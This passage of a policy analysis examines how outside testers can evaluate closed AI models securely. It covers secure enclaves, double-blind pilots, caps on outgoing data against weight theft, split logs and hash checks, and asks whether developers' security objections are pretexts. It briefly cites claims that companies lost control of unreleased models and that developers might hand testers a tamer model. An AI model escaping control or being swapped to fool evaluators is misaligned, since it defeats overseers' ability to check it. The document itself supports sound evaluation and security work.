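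American law disrupted the arrangement, although the United States was not a party to it. In 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Because the centre was legally part of Huawei, it had trouble getting some testing tools, and in November 2020 it moved to a new company that was not on the list. The NCSC also feared that tighter US rules would prevent it from giving enough assurance about some new products. Britain then banned new Huawei 5G equipment, and the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) told phone companies to remove existing equipment from public 5G networks by the end of 2027.

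No theft of Huawei's code from the centre has become public. Outsiders have found the centre harder to judge since the last public report appeared in 2021. In June 2024 TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government had closed the oversight board.

### Microsoft's reading rooms

Microsoft's Transparency Centers host visiting officials and have no permanent team of government-vetted engineers. Microsoft added a centre in Singapore to those in Redmond and Brussels (Microsoft, 2016), and announced another in Brazil in October 2016. Ten of the nearly 40 members of its programme at the time were from the Asia-Pacific region, so many of those agencies could inspect American code in a country that was neither their own nor Microsoft's.

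A critic quoted in Linux Today's *Redmond Fights FOSS Openness With Transparency Centers* argued that reviewers should inspect code on machines they control, then compile it and compare the result with the product on sale. The Banbury engineers struggled to make the same comparison. The critic's version requires the company to hand over its source code, whereas Huawei could allow the comparison inside a building it owned.

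### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides' secrets without a guarded building. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, which starts with a processor that has unique secret numbers burned into it at the factory.

1. The chip uses its secret numbers to make a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
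2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. The company running the computer sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip calculates a hash of each piece of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The chip signs the hashes, and this signed statement is the attestation.
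4. The developer and the tester each ask for the attestation and include a fresh random number in the request, so that nobody can send them an old one. They compare the hashes with those of software they trust.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. The enclave runs the code that both sides have approved, sends out the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the temporary key.

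Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. An approved program could still copy the tester's questions to the developer, so each side wants to read the other's code first. But that code may be secret, because the program that runs a model reveals the model's architecture.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. Software checks that the hidden code uses only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data out.

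### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's secret questions.

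Anthropic and AISI each first published a mock version of their material. A researcher wrote the test code using the mocks, both organisations approved the code, and the enclave then fetched the weights and the questions. Only the researcher got the results. AISI could not see the weights and Anthropic could not see the questions, but the model's architecture was visible. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and running the model took 71 seconds, or 4% of that time, and writing the code and agreeing to run it took the rest.

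The first test with real secrets came in 2026, when Google DeepMind let two outside organisations evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, used questions from the industry group MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

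In the Singapore test, a foreign institute examined an American company's closed model and neither side handed over its secrets. But the "double-blind" protection was incomplete. Some of Google's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so outsiders could not inspect all of the code. They also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that its hash was correct. Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the code problem and accepted it for a pilot. A government with classified questions would want someone other than Google to check the attestation.

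In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to be especially useful for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies. Both pilots, however, were limited to sending a model questions and collecting its answers, without examining its activations or fine-tuning it. Both also ran on a single AI chip, while the largest models need many chips working together.

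### Six ways to arrange a test

In the simplest arrangement, the tester sends the developer a file of questions and gets the answers back. The tester needs no login, so there is none for a thief to steal. But the tester cannot quickly follow up an interesting answer, and the developer sees every question and might train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

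A private API, AISI's usual arrangement, lets the tester send its own questions and adapt them as it goes. The developer can also build the API to return activations or log-probabilities. The login is a weak point, because an evaluator might store it carelessly or reveal it in reply to a phishing email (Tlaie and Farrell 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*). The questions also reach the developer's servers in readable form, so the tester relies on a promise that nobody will keep or study them.

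Testers can work in a supervised room at the developer's premises, on its machines. They can read code, fine-tune the model and study its internals, then leave with notes that the developer has checked. Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site testing the most secure option, but they expect states to resist compulsory visits as an intrusion on their sovereignty and a possible cover for espionage, and they suggest voluntary visits for now. If the room is in the United States, showing a foreign visitor a safeguard's source code may be a deemed export.

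A remote desktop gives similar access without the journey. A tester in London sees the screen of a computer in the developer's data centre and types commands, while the files stay there. The tester can still photograph the screen. Malicious code could also hide data in the screen image sent to the tester, so the developer needs to limit how much data the image can carry.

A secure enclave lets the tester run any code the developer approves and releases only the agreed results. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought enclaves were the most promising way to keep material private in a remote test, but they did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. They thought another method, computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, was far from ready for modern language models.

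The two sides can also put the machine in a third country, so that neither has physical control of it. This makes most sense with an enclave, because otherwise the host country could read the weights. But the developer has to export its weights and guard another copy, and the host's courts gain power over the machine.

| Design | What the tester can do | What can leave | Who can see the questions | Whose law applies |
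|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the questions | Ask a fixed set of questions | Answers | Tester and developer | Developer's country |
| Private API | Ask, adapt and use any internals the API returns | Answers and those internals | Tester, and the developer if it breaks its promise | Developer's country |
| Supervised room | Whatever the developer allows, including reading code | Checked notes and memories | Tester and usually the developer | Country where the room is |
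| Remote desktop | Much the same, from abroad | Pictures of the screen | Tester and usually the developer | Both countries, since code on the screen may count as an export |
| Secure enclave | Run code that both sides approve | Agreed results | Tester only, if the enclave works | Country where the machine is |
| Host in a third country | Depends on the design used there | Depends on the design used there | Tester only, if it uses an enclave | Host's country, and the developer's for the export |

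In every design, the tester's own country also has legal power over whatever the tester brings home.

### Capping the data that leaves

A developer can protect the weights in any of these designs by limiting how fast data can leave. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection:

*time* = *size* ÷ *speed*

If the weights fill one terabyte, copying them out at one megabyte per second takes about 12 days. At ten kilobytes per second it takes a little over three years, by which time the model would be obsolete. During a 30-day test at the slower speed, testers could copy out at most 26 gigabytes, or 2.6% of the weights.

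*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that a limit on outgoing data works whatever method the thief uses. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for stopping the most capable state attackers, calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The developer should set the limit with a wide margin, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that a thief can steal the weights faster by compressing them first.

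Ten kilobytes per second is enough for most tests that use only text. At that speed, 100,000 answers of five kilobytes each take 14 hours to send. Activations are much larger. If a model has 100 layers and each passes on 10,000 numbers of two bytes, every word produces two megabytes of activations. Sending those for a single 500-word answer would take 28 hours. The tester therefore has to analyse them inside the protected area and send out only the result, perhaps one score per answer. Thiergart and colleagues recommend processing data there.

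The developer also has to cap the combined data rate for all testers. If ten governments each get ten kilobytes per second and one group of hackers breaks into all ten, the hackers could extract the weights in 116 days. A remote desktop has a similar problem because a sharp moving picture can easily use a megabyte per second, so the developer would have to limit it to a slow, compressed picture.

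A cap does little against distillation, because a model's answers take up much less space than its weights. At five kilobytes each, the 150,000 or so exchanges with Claude that DeepSeek allegedly collected would fit through the ten-kilobyte-per-second cap in 21 hours. All 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint would take about three months. To prevent distillation, the developer also needs to limit the number and kind of questions, which may interfere with the test.

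A cap on transfer speed also does not stop testers from taking away what they have learned. At ten kilobytes per second, a 200-character jailbreak takes a fiftieth of a second to transfer, and a tester can also remember it.

### Checking that the model is the real one

A tester may suspect that the developer has supplied a tamer model than the one it sells. Charnock and colleagues note that testers often cannot verify the information they get about models. Tlaie and Farrell suggest comparing hashes to check that the tested model is the one being sold, roughly the purpose that binary equivalence served for Huawei's products.

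The developer would first give the tester a hash of the weights it plans to release. The enclave would calculate the hash of the weights it received and include it in the attestation. After the release, the servers that answer the public would attest to the hash of the weights they are running. If all three hashes match, the tester examined the weights that customers are using. No one can reconstruct the weights from a hash, which is only a few dozen bytes long.

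This check works only if the public servers also run enclaves, which would be a large change for most developers. It also covers only the weights, although filters and standing instructions affect what users see. A mismatch may have a good explanation, such as the developer fixing a fault that the tester found. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would need a new check each time. The Banbury engineers had the same trouble with Huawei's many versions.

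A tester without an enclave can repeat some of its questions on the public product after release. If the answers differ much more than chance would explain, the tester can ask the developer why. This check does not work for a helpful-only version, because that version is never released to the public.

### Logs that both sides can accept

Logs can help a developer catch a thief, but they can also expose questions the tester wants to keep secret. The companies keep no logs of AISI's tests, and the European Commission can order developers to turn off logging when an evaluation requires it. A developer may therefore have little evidence after a theft.

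Splitting the log in two would serve both sides better. The developer would see one part, which would record only when each account was active and how much data left the system. The other part would contain the questions and answers, encrypted so that nobody could open it alone.

One way to lock the second part uses a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The system picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

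*y* = 7 + 3*x*

The scheme gives the developer the point (1, 10), the tester (2, 13) and an independent custodian, perhaps a retired judge, (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key, 7, where it crosses the vertical axis. One holder alone cannot identify the line, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a holder learns nothing about the key from one point.

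If the first part of the log shows a suspicious transfer, the developer can ask the custodian to help it open the second part. The tester cannot block this, but because the developer needs the custodian's help, it cannot read the tester's questions simply out of curiosity. A tester accused of theft can likewise ask the custodian to help it open the second part to clear its name. If the three holders are in different countries, a government that issues a secret order can obtain only the share held in its own country.

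The two sides also need to know that nobody has edited the log. Each entry can include the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Tlaie and Farrell propose tamper-evident records of this kind. In the 2024 pilot, the two organisations shared a log of actions.

The program that writes the log is the weak point. With an ordinary private API, the developer's server receives the questions before it encrypts them, so the tester still has to trust the developer. Attested software inside an enclave can encrypt the questions before anyone outside sees them.

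### Where enclaves fall short

In 2025 researchers published attacks on enclave hardware that work if the attacker has physical access to the machine. Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers do not promise to stop physical attacks, so it still matters who holds the machine. If it is in the developer's data centre, the tester has to trust the developer not to tamper with it to read the test questions. Moving it to the tester's building means the developer has to trust the tester with the model's weights. A third-country host helps if both sides trust the host's guards.

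Enclaves also depend on a few chip makers. Both pilots used Nvidia chips with a processor from AMD or Intel, all American companies. If one of them mishandled the keys that certify its chips, an impostor could pass as a genuine enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues say an enclave is secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. That may reassure Britain, but it will not reassure a government that fears Washington, because American law applies to Google, Intel and Nvidia and can require companies to help the American government in secret.

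Deep research is the hardest work to do in an enclave. A researcher looking for signs of deception in a model's activations might try 50 small changes to an experiment in a day. In the 2024 pilot, writing and approving one piece of code took almost 27 minutes, so 50 changes would take about 22 hours.

The two sides could approve a set of basic operations in advance and let the researcher combine them freely. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could combine individually harmless operations to extract data, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. A strict data cap would limit the damage. A supervised room is still better for open-ended work, because one of the developer's staff can watch an unexpected experiment and decide in seconds whether to allow it.

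### Which fears each design answers

This table compares each design with giving the tester a copy of the weights. It assumes that the developer caps outgoing data.

| Design | Leaked secrets | Espionage | Compulsion under foreign law | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs the questions | Reduces, since the tester gets only answers | Removes the risk of losing the weights through the tester | Reduces | Leaves |
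| Private API | Reduces | Reduces, though a thief can use a stolen login | Reduces | Leaves |
| Supervised room | Reduces, but testers remember what they read | Reduces, but a spy can still study the code | Reduces, but a state can question its testers when they return | Leaves |
| Remote desktop | Reduces, but testers can photograph the screen | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves |
| Secure enclave at the developer's site | Reduces, since only agreed results come out | Reduces, but the hardware may have flaws | Reduces | Leaves |
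| Secure enclave in a third country | Reduces | Reduces less, because there is another copy to steal | Reduces for the tester's country, but adds the host's | Leaves |

The six designs protect best against espionage, because spies want the weights most and all six can stop the tester from taking them. They protect less against leaks and foreign law, because a useful test produces findings, such as a list of jailbreaks, that the tester can lose or its government can demand.

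No testing arrangement removes the fear that giving one government access will set a precedent for others. Singapore has tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, so Google would need a reason other than the security of the weights to refuse another government the same test.

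## Whether the objections are genuine, judged across the cases

A developer that fears only theft should be willing to accept a test in which the foreign tester never gets a copy of the weights. If it refuses that, it may have another concern, such as meeting a launch date or avoiding a fine. Governments invite the same suspicion when they cite security to keep a model from an ally's testers.

### What makes an objection a pretext

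An objection is a pretext if the objector would refuse access even without the stated reason, and would not refuse for that reason alone. The reason can still be true. A company may be right that a ministry's network is insecure and yet refuse mainly because it wants to launch in March.

Many objectors have several motives. This table sorts the objectors by whether each motive alone would be enough to make them object, and shows what happens if somebody makes the test secure.

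| Security alone is enough | Another motive alone is enough | Kind of objection | Response to a secure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Sincere | Agrees |
| No | Yes | Pretext | Still refuses |
| Yes | Yes | Doubly motivated | Still refuses |
| No | No, but the two together are | Combined | Agrees |

A developer that has real security fears and also wants to protect its launch would refuse an insecure test even if nobody threatened that launch. It is easy to mistake for a developer using security as a pretext, because both refuse a secure test.

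American courts also allow for mixed motives. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The department said the answers would help enforce voting rights law, but the evidence showed that officials had decided to add the question before looking for a reason. But the court also said that a stated reason does not fail merely because officials had unstated ones too.

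### Four tests

One test is whether the objector gives equal or riskier access to its customers, its contractors or its home government. When Anthropic and OpenAI still chose who could use their most powerful models, they often included major enterprise customers, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report. A large company's staff are not obviously more careful than AISI's. But customers pay, and a developer may sensibly take a risk that earns money and refuse one that doesn't. So unequal access shows that the objector can tolerate the risk, but it doesn't show that the objector made the risk up.

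Another test is whether the objector accepts an arrangement that removes the stated risk. For example, Huawei let engineers vetted by GCHQ read its source code in a building Huawei owned. The arrangement has to match the objection, since an enclave would not address a developer's concern about setting a precedent.

An objection that appeared only when a commercial or political stake did can also suggest that it is not genuine. Finally, an objection should be specific enough to check. An auditor can check a complaint that a tester's network does not record outgoing data, but not a vague reference to "security concerns". A government with secret evidence can show it to a judge or to legislators with security clearance.

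An objector's response to a safer arrangement reveals more about its sincerity than the timing of its objection does. An example with invented figures illustrates this. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an objection is a pretext. If sincere objectors refuse a secure test 20% of the time and pretextual ones 80%, a refusal raises that chance to 80%. Timing is less informative because governments tend to ask for access just before a launch, so even sincere objections often coincide with a commercial stake. If 70% of sincere objections and 90% of pretextual ones coincide with one, the coincidence raises the chance of a pretext from 50% to only 56%.

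### Facebook, X and the researchers they shut out

Social media companies gave similar reasons for refusing outside researchers, and regulators have judged some of those reasons. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising. Volunteers had installed the researchers' browser extension, which copied the ads they saw on Facebook and information about why they saw them. Facebook said the extension also collected data about people who had not agreed to this, and that it disabled the accounts to protect privacy under its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

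The FTC disagreed within days. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook conceded that the settlement had not required it to disable the accounts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

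The legal reason was wrong and the factual one was at best exaggerated. Facebook still had cause to worry about researchers. A few years earlier an academic had harvested data on up to 87 million users for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and the scandal led to the 2019 settlement and a $5 billion penalty. But Facebook could have inspected the extension and asked for changes, and it also had an interest in keeping outsiders from studying its advertising.

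On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. It was the Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. X's terms banned automated collection of public posts, even by researchers entitled to access under the Act, and the Commission found that X's process for granting access created unnecessary barriers. In preliminary findings in 2024, the Commission had said the process left some researchers no choice but to pay disproportionately high fees.

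X sold access to the same posts, so it could not credibly argue that they were too sensitive for outsiders to see. Its owner, Elon Musk, had complained in 2023 that AI companies were copying posts on a huge scale. That was a real problem, but a limit on volume would have addressed it while still letting someone study a few thousand posts about an election.

Outsiders could judge these companies' reasons because the FTC knew what its own settlement said, Mozilla could read the extension's code, and X published its terms. AI developers' reasons are harder to judge because they depend on confidential agreements and on the security of computers that outsiders cannot inspect.

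### The cases compared

This table applies the four tests to the earlier cases. The judgements in the last column are based on public evidence, and internal documents could change several of them.

| Objection and stated reason | Do others get equal or riskier access? | Does the objector accept a safer arrangement? | Did it appear with a stake? | Can anyone check it? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
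| AI companies refuse Britain the weights, 2023: precedent | Partly, cloud companies host some models | Yes, remote access | No clear sign | Partly | Mostly sincere |
| US order against Anthropic, June 2026: foreign military intelligence | Yes, foreign staff of approved US organisations from 26 June | Yes, a new classifier and promises | Yes, after a dispute with the Pentagon | Hardly, the letter gave no details | Mixed |
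| White House hold on AISI, September 2026: US systems first | Yes, American organisations | None known | Unclear | Partly | Mixed, with an open preference for Americans |
| Anthropic's slow deal with ENISA, 2026: secure access | Yes, AISI and many companies | Yes, after months | Unclear | No, the terms are secret | Mixed |
| BSA and CCIA Europe on EU access, 2026: secrecy and proportionality | Yes, some members show governments source code | Partly | Yes, when access became compulsory | Yes | Mixed |
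| Symantec on source code reviews, 2016–17: leaked flaws | No, it came to refuse every government | No | No, refusing cost it sales | Partly | Mostly sincere |
| Software companies on China's bank rules, 2015: secrecy | Yes, IBM let several countries read code | Yes, IBM's supervised review | Yes, the rules threatened sales | Yes | Mixed |
| Phone makers on India's code review, 2026: secrecy and privacy | No known case for phones | Yes, their own test reports | No clear sign | Yes | Mostly sincere |
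| Apple on Britain's notice, 2025: users' security | Partly, a state-owned company stores Chinese users' iCloud data | None would keep the encryption intact | No, Apple withdrew a feature | Yes | Mostly sincere |
| Systran on the Commission's tender, 2003: its know-how | No known case | Possibly, a paid licence | Yes, when it could lose the work | Yes | Openly commercial |

Systran's case shows that a commercial objection can be legitimate, because the company claimed only to be protecting its property.

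A refusal is more credible when the objector loses something by refusing. Symantec gave up sales, and Apple gave up a feature its customers wanted. An AI developer that turns away a foreign tester usually loses little in the short term and may save several weeks, so outsiders have less reason to believe its objection is genuine.

### Showing code to Moscow but not to Brussels

The companies that showed Russia their source code to win sales there evidently decided the sales were worth the security risk. Symantec refused, citing security, but it had little Russian business to lose. Its concern may have been sincere, but it might still have agreed if more sales had been at stake.

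This history is awkward for BSA, which wanted source code removed from the European Commission's access list. Microsoft, one of its members, had let Russia and China read Windows code since 2003. BSA can make a good security argument that the cases differ, because Microsoft chose what to show and on what machines, while the Commission can impose its own conditions. Another difference, unrelated to theft, is that the Commission can punish a developer, whereas Microsoft faced no fine for what the reviewers found.

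The trade associations do not reject all access to weights. BSA (2026) asked for "proportionate oversight and robust procedural safeguards", and its longer submission accepted secure hardware. CCIA Europe's proposed last-resort rule would still allow deeper access. It would be more revealing to know whether the associations would accept a compulsory test in which software inside an enclave analyses the model's activations, but they have not faced that question. If they refused such a test as well, fear of theft would be a poor explanation for their objections.

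### London, Brussels and the same model

In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, its most experienced foreign tester. Days later ENISA, a newcomer, got Mythos 5, which AISI had already tested. Neither agency had the newer model, so the decisions were less contradictory than they seemed. They look more like a limit on all foreigners than a judgement about either agency's computers.

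The bigger difference came in the spring, when AISI had access to Mythos and ENISA didn't. AISI's experience could justify a head start, but hardly one of five months. In the end, Anthropic did not wait for ENISA's secure platform, so either the two sides had agreed on some other protection or security had not been the main obstacle.

The July incident did give Anthropic a specific security reason for caution with AISI. The company could show that this reason was decisive by identifying the containment measures that the private firms testing Fable 5.1 used and AISI could not.

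### A reason that rests on nationality

Stan reported that the White House gave two reasons for its hold on British testing: the security of US systems and the developers' American nationality. These reasons lead to different expectations about how the hold would end.

Diplomacy or a change in White House priorities probably mattered more to the reversal than security or nationality. If security had been decisive, the hold should have ended when US systems were ready or AISI had contained its tests better, but nobody announced that US systems were ready, and AISI said in October that its security work was not finished. Nationality doesn't explain the reversal well either, because the developers are still American.

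If an official openly says they favour their own country's agencies, that preference is not a pretext. But an ally can't resolve the objection by improving its security. AISI could install better monitoring or hire guards and would still not be a US agency.

### How developers treat their own government

The US government's requests are a useful comparison, because an American developer does not have to fear foreign law or a foreign spy service when its own government asks for access. If it still resists, it must have other reasons, and those reasons probably also apply when foreign governments ask.

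Developers appear to withhold model weights from American and British testers alike, since there is no public account of CAISI or AISI receiving them. This supports the developers' claim that they guard weights from everyone.

We can learn more about their other motives from their reactions to proposed laws. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger.

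The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic was therefore willing to let outsiders in but wanted tight limits on what could happen after they reported. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft puts business interests ahead of safety and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes. A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic had good reason to want a clear legal threshold, because in June the government had forced two of its models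 offline without ever putting the evidence in writing.

Developers also disagree with one another. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. All three companies have valuable secrets to protect, so secrecy alone can't explain why they took different sides.

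The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, may be a harder test of developers' attitudes. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Two rival bills rely on independent organisations instead (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The SAFE AI draft appeared only in early December, so developers have had little time to respond.

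If AI companies accept American officials on site but refuse British officials under the same supervision, they are probably concerned about foreign law or espionage. If they object just as strongly to the American officials, they are more likely to be worried about what any government might find or do. Objecting to both would not prove bad faith, however, since American officials can also leak secrets.

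### Evidence that the fear of theft is real

People do steal AI secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The material covered the chips and software Google uses to train large models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he began taking it while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him.

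The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, but in August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that nothing at the trial indicated Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The State Department later sanctioned his business network while he appealed (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

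Similar cases have occurred in self-driving car research. Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google, received an 18-month sentence in 2020 before Donald Trump pardoned him. Xiaolang Zhang, who took secrets from Apple's car project, pleaded guilty in 2022. These convictions show that the secrets are worth stealing and that companies struggle to protect them. But all three men were employees, so the cases provide little evidence about the danger from government testers.

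State hacking gives developers a better reason to worry about governments, including their own. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the National Security Agency (NSA). North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, which now houses CAISI. The NSA failed to keep its own hacking tools secure, so a developer can reasonably doubt that a small testing institute can guard a frontier model.

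A developer with sincere security concerns might refuse to hand over a copy of its model's weights even if it thought theft very unlikely, because it couldn't undo a theft but could run a postponed test later. This reasoning hardly applies to a supervised test on the developer's own computers.

### What a developer gains by avoiding a test

A test can delay a launch, which gives developers a commercial motive to object. Suppose a new model would add 10% to the revenue of a developer that takes in €20 billion a year. Postponing the launch by 28 days, roughly the 20 business days that the EU's code considers appropriate for most evaluations, would cost the developer about €153 million in sales. There is some evidence of this motive, since staff at AI companies cited delay as well as leaked secrets when they explained in 2024 why AISI had not received their models.

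A tester's findings can cost a developer more than a delay. A developer that does not know about a fault can say it acted reasonably, but a tester's report removes that defence. The European Commission could use the findings to support a fine or a withdrawal from the market. Under the SAFE AI Act, American developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and a report warning of such an action would be valuable evidence for a victim's lawyer.

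Companies also have some control over what the public learns. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies (ARI, 2026) accused AI companies of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They wrote that voluntary transparency will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". These groups want binding rules, so they have reason to put the case strongly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank study of state laws, found that the toughest AI bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had passed. That fits the view that companies tolerate scrutiny until it becomes burdensome, though bills fail for many other reasons.

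AISI's record is the main evidence against this account. OpenAI and Anthropic helped AISI staff attack their safeguards, then published some of the faults the staff found. A company that simply wanted to avoid knowing about its faults would not do that. But a company that cooperates with AISI might still prefer a tester that reports privately and cannot fine it to one with the Commission's powers. On the public evidence, developers' concern about the security of their model weights looks sincere, but their resistance to compulsory testing probably also reflects worries about delay and liability.

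### What would settle the question

Telling apart a developer's motives for objecting requires an offer that removes one motive but not the others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed American framework that comes close to such an offer. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer that opposed this framework could not easily cite delay as the reason. If it supported the framework but fought an otherwise identical law that let CAISI block releases, its main concern would be launching the model rather than protecting its secrets.

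A regulator could check whether fear of liability lies behind a developer's security objection by promising not to base fines on the findings of a voluntary test, provided the developer fixed the faults. If the developer then dropped the objection although the computers and staff were the same, liability had been the real obstacle.

Developers' treatment of private auditors will soon provide another comparison. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. If a developer let an American auditing firm examine a model's activations but refused AISI the same work in the same room, with the same limits on outgoing data, the security would be identical. The developer would have to justify the refusal by something specific to AISI, such as its links to GCHQ or the precedent for other governments.

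Dated internal records would be even better evidence. An assessment of AISI's network written before the institute asked for a model would suggest that the objection was sincere, while one commissioned after managers had decided to refuse would suggest a pretext. The Commission can request documents from developers, and Congress can demand them from the Commerce Department.

The White House could also publish the security standard that a foreign institute must meet. If AISI met it and still didn't get the next model, British officials could reasonably conclude that security was not the reason.
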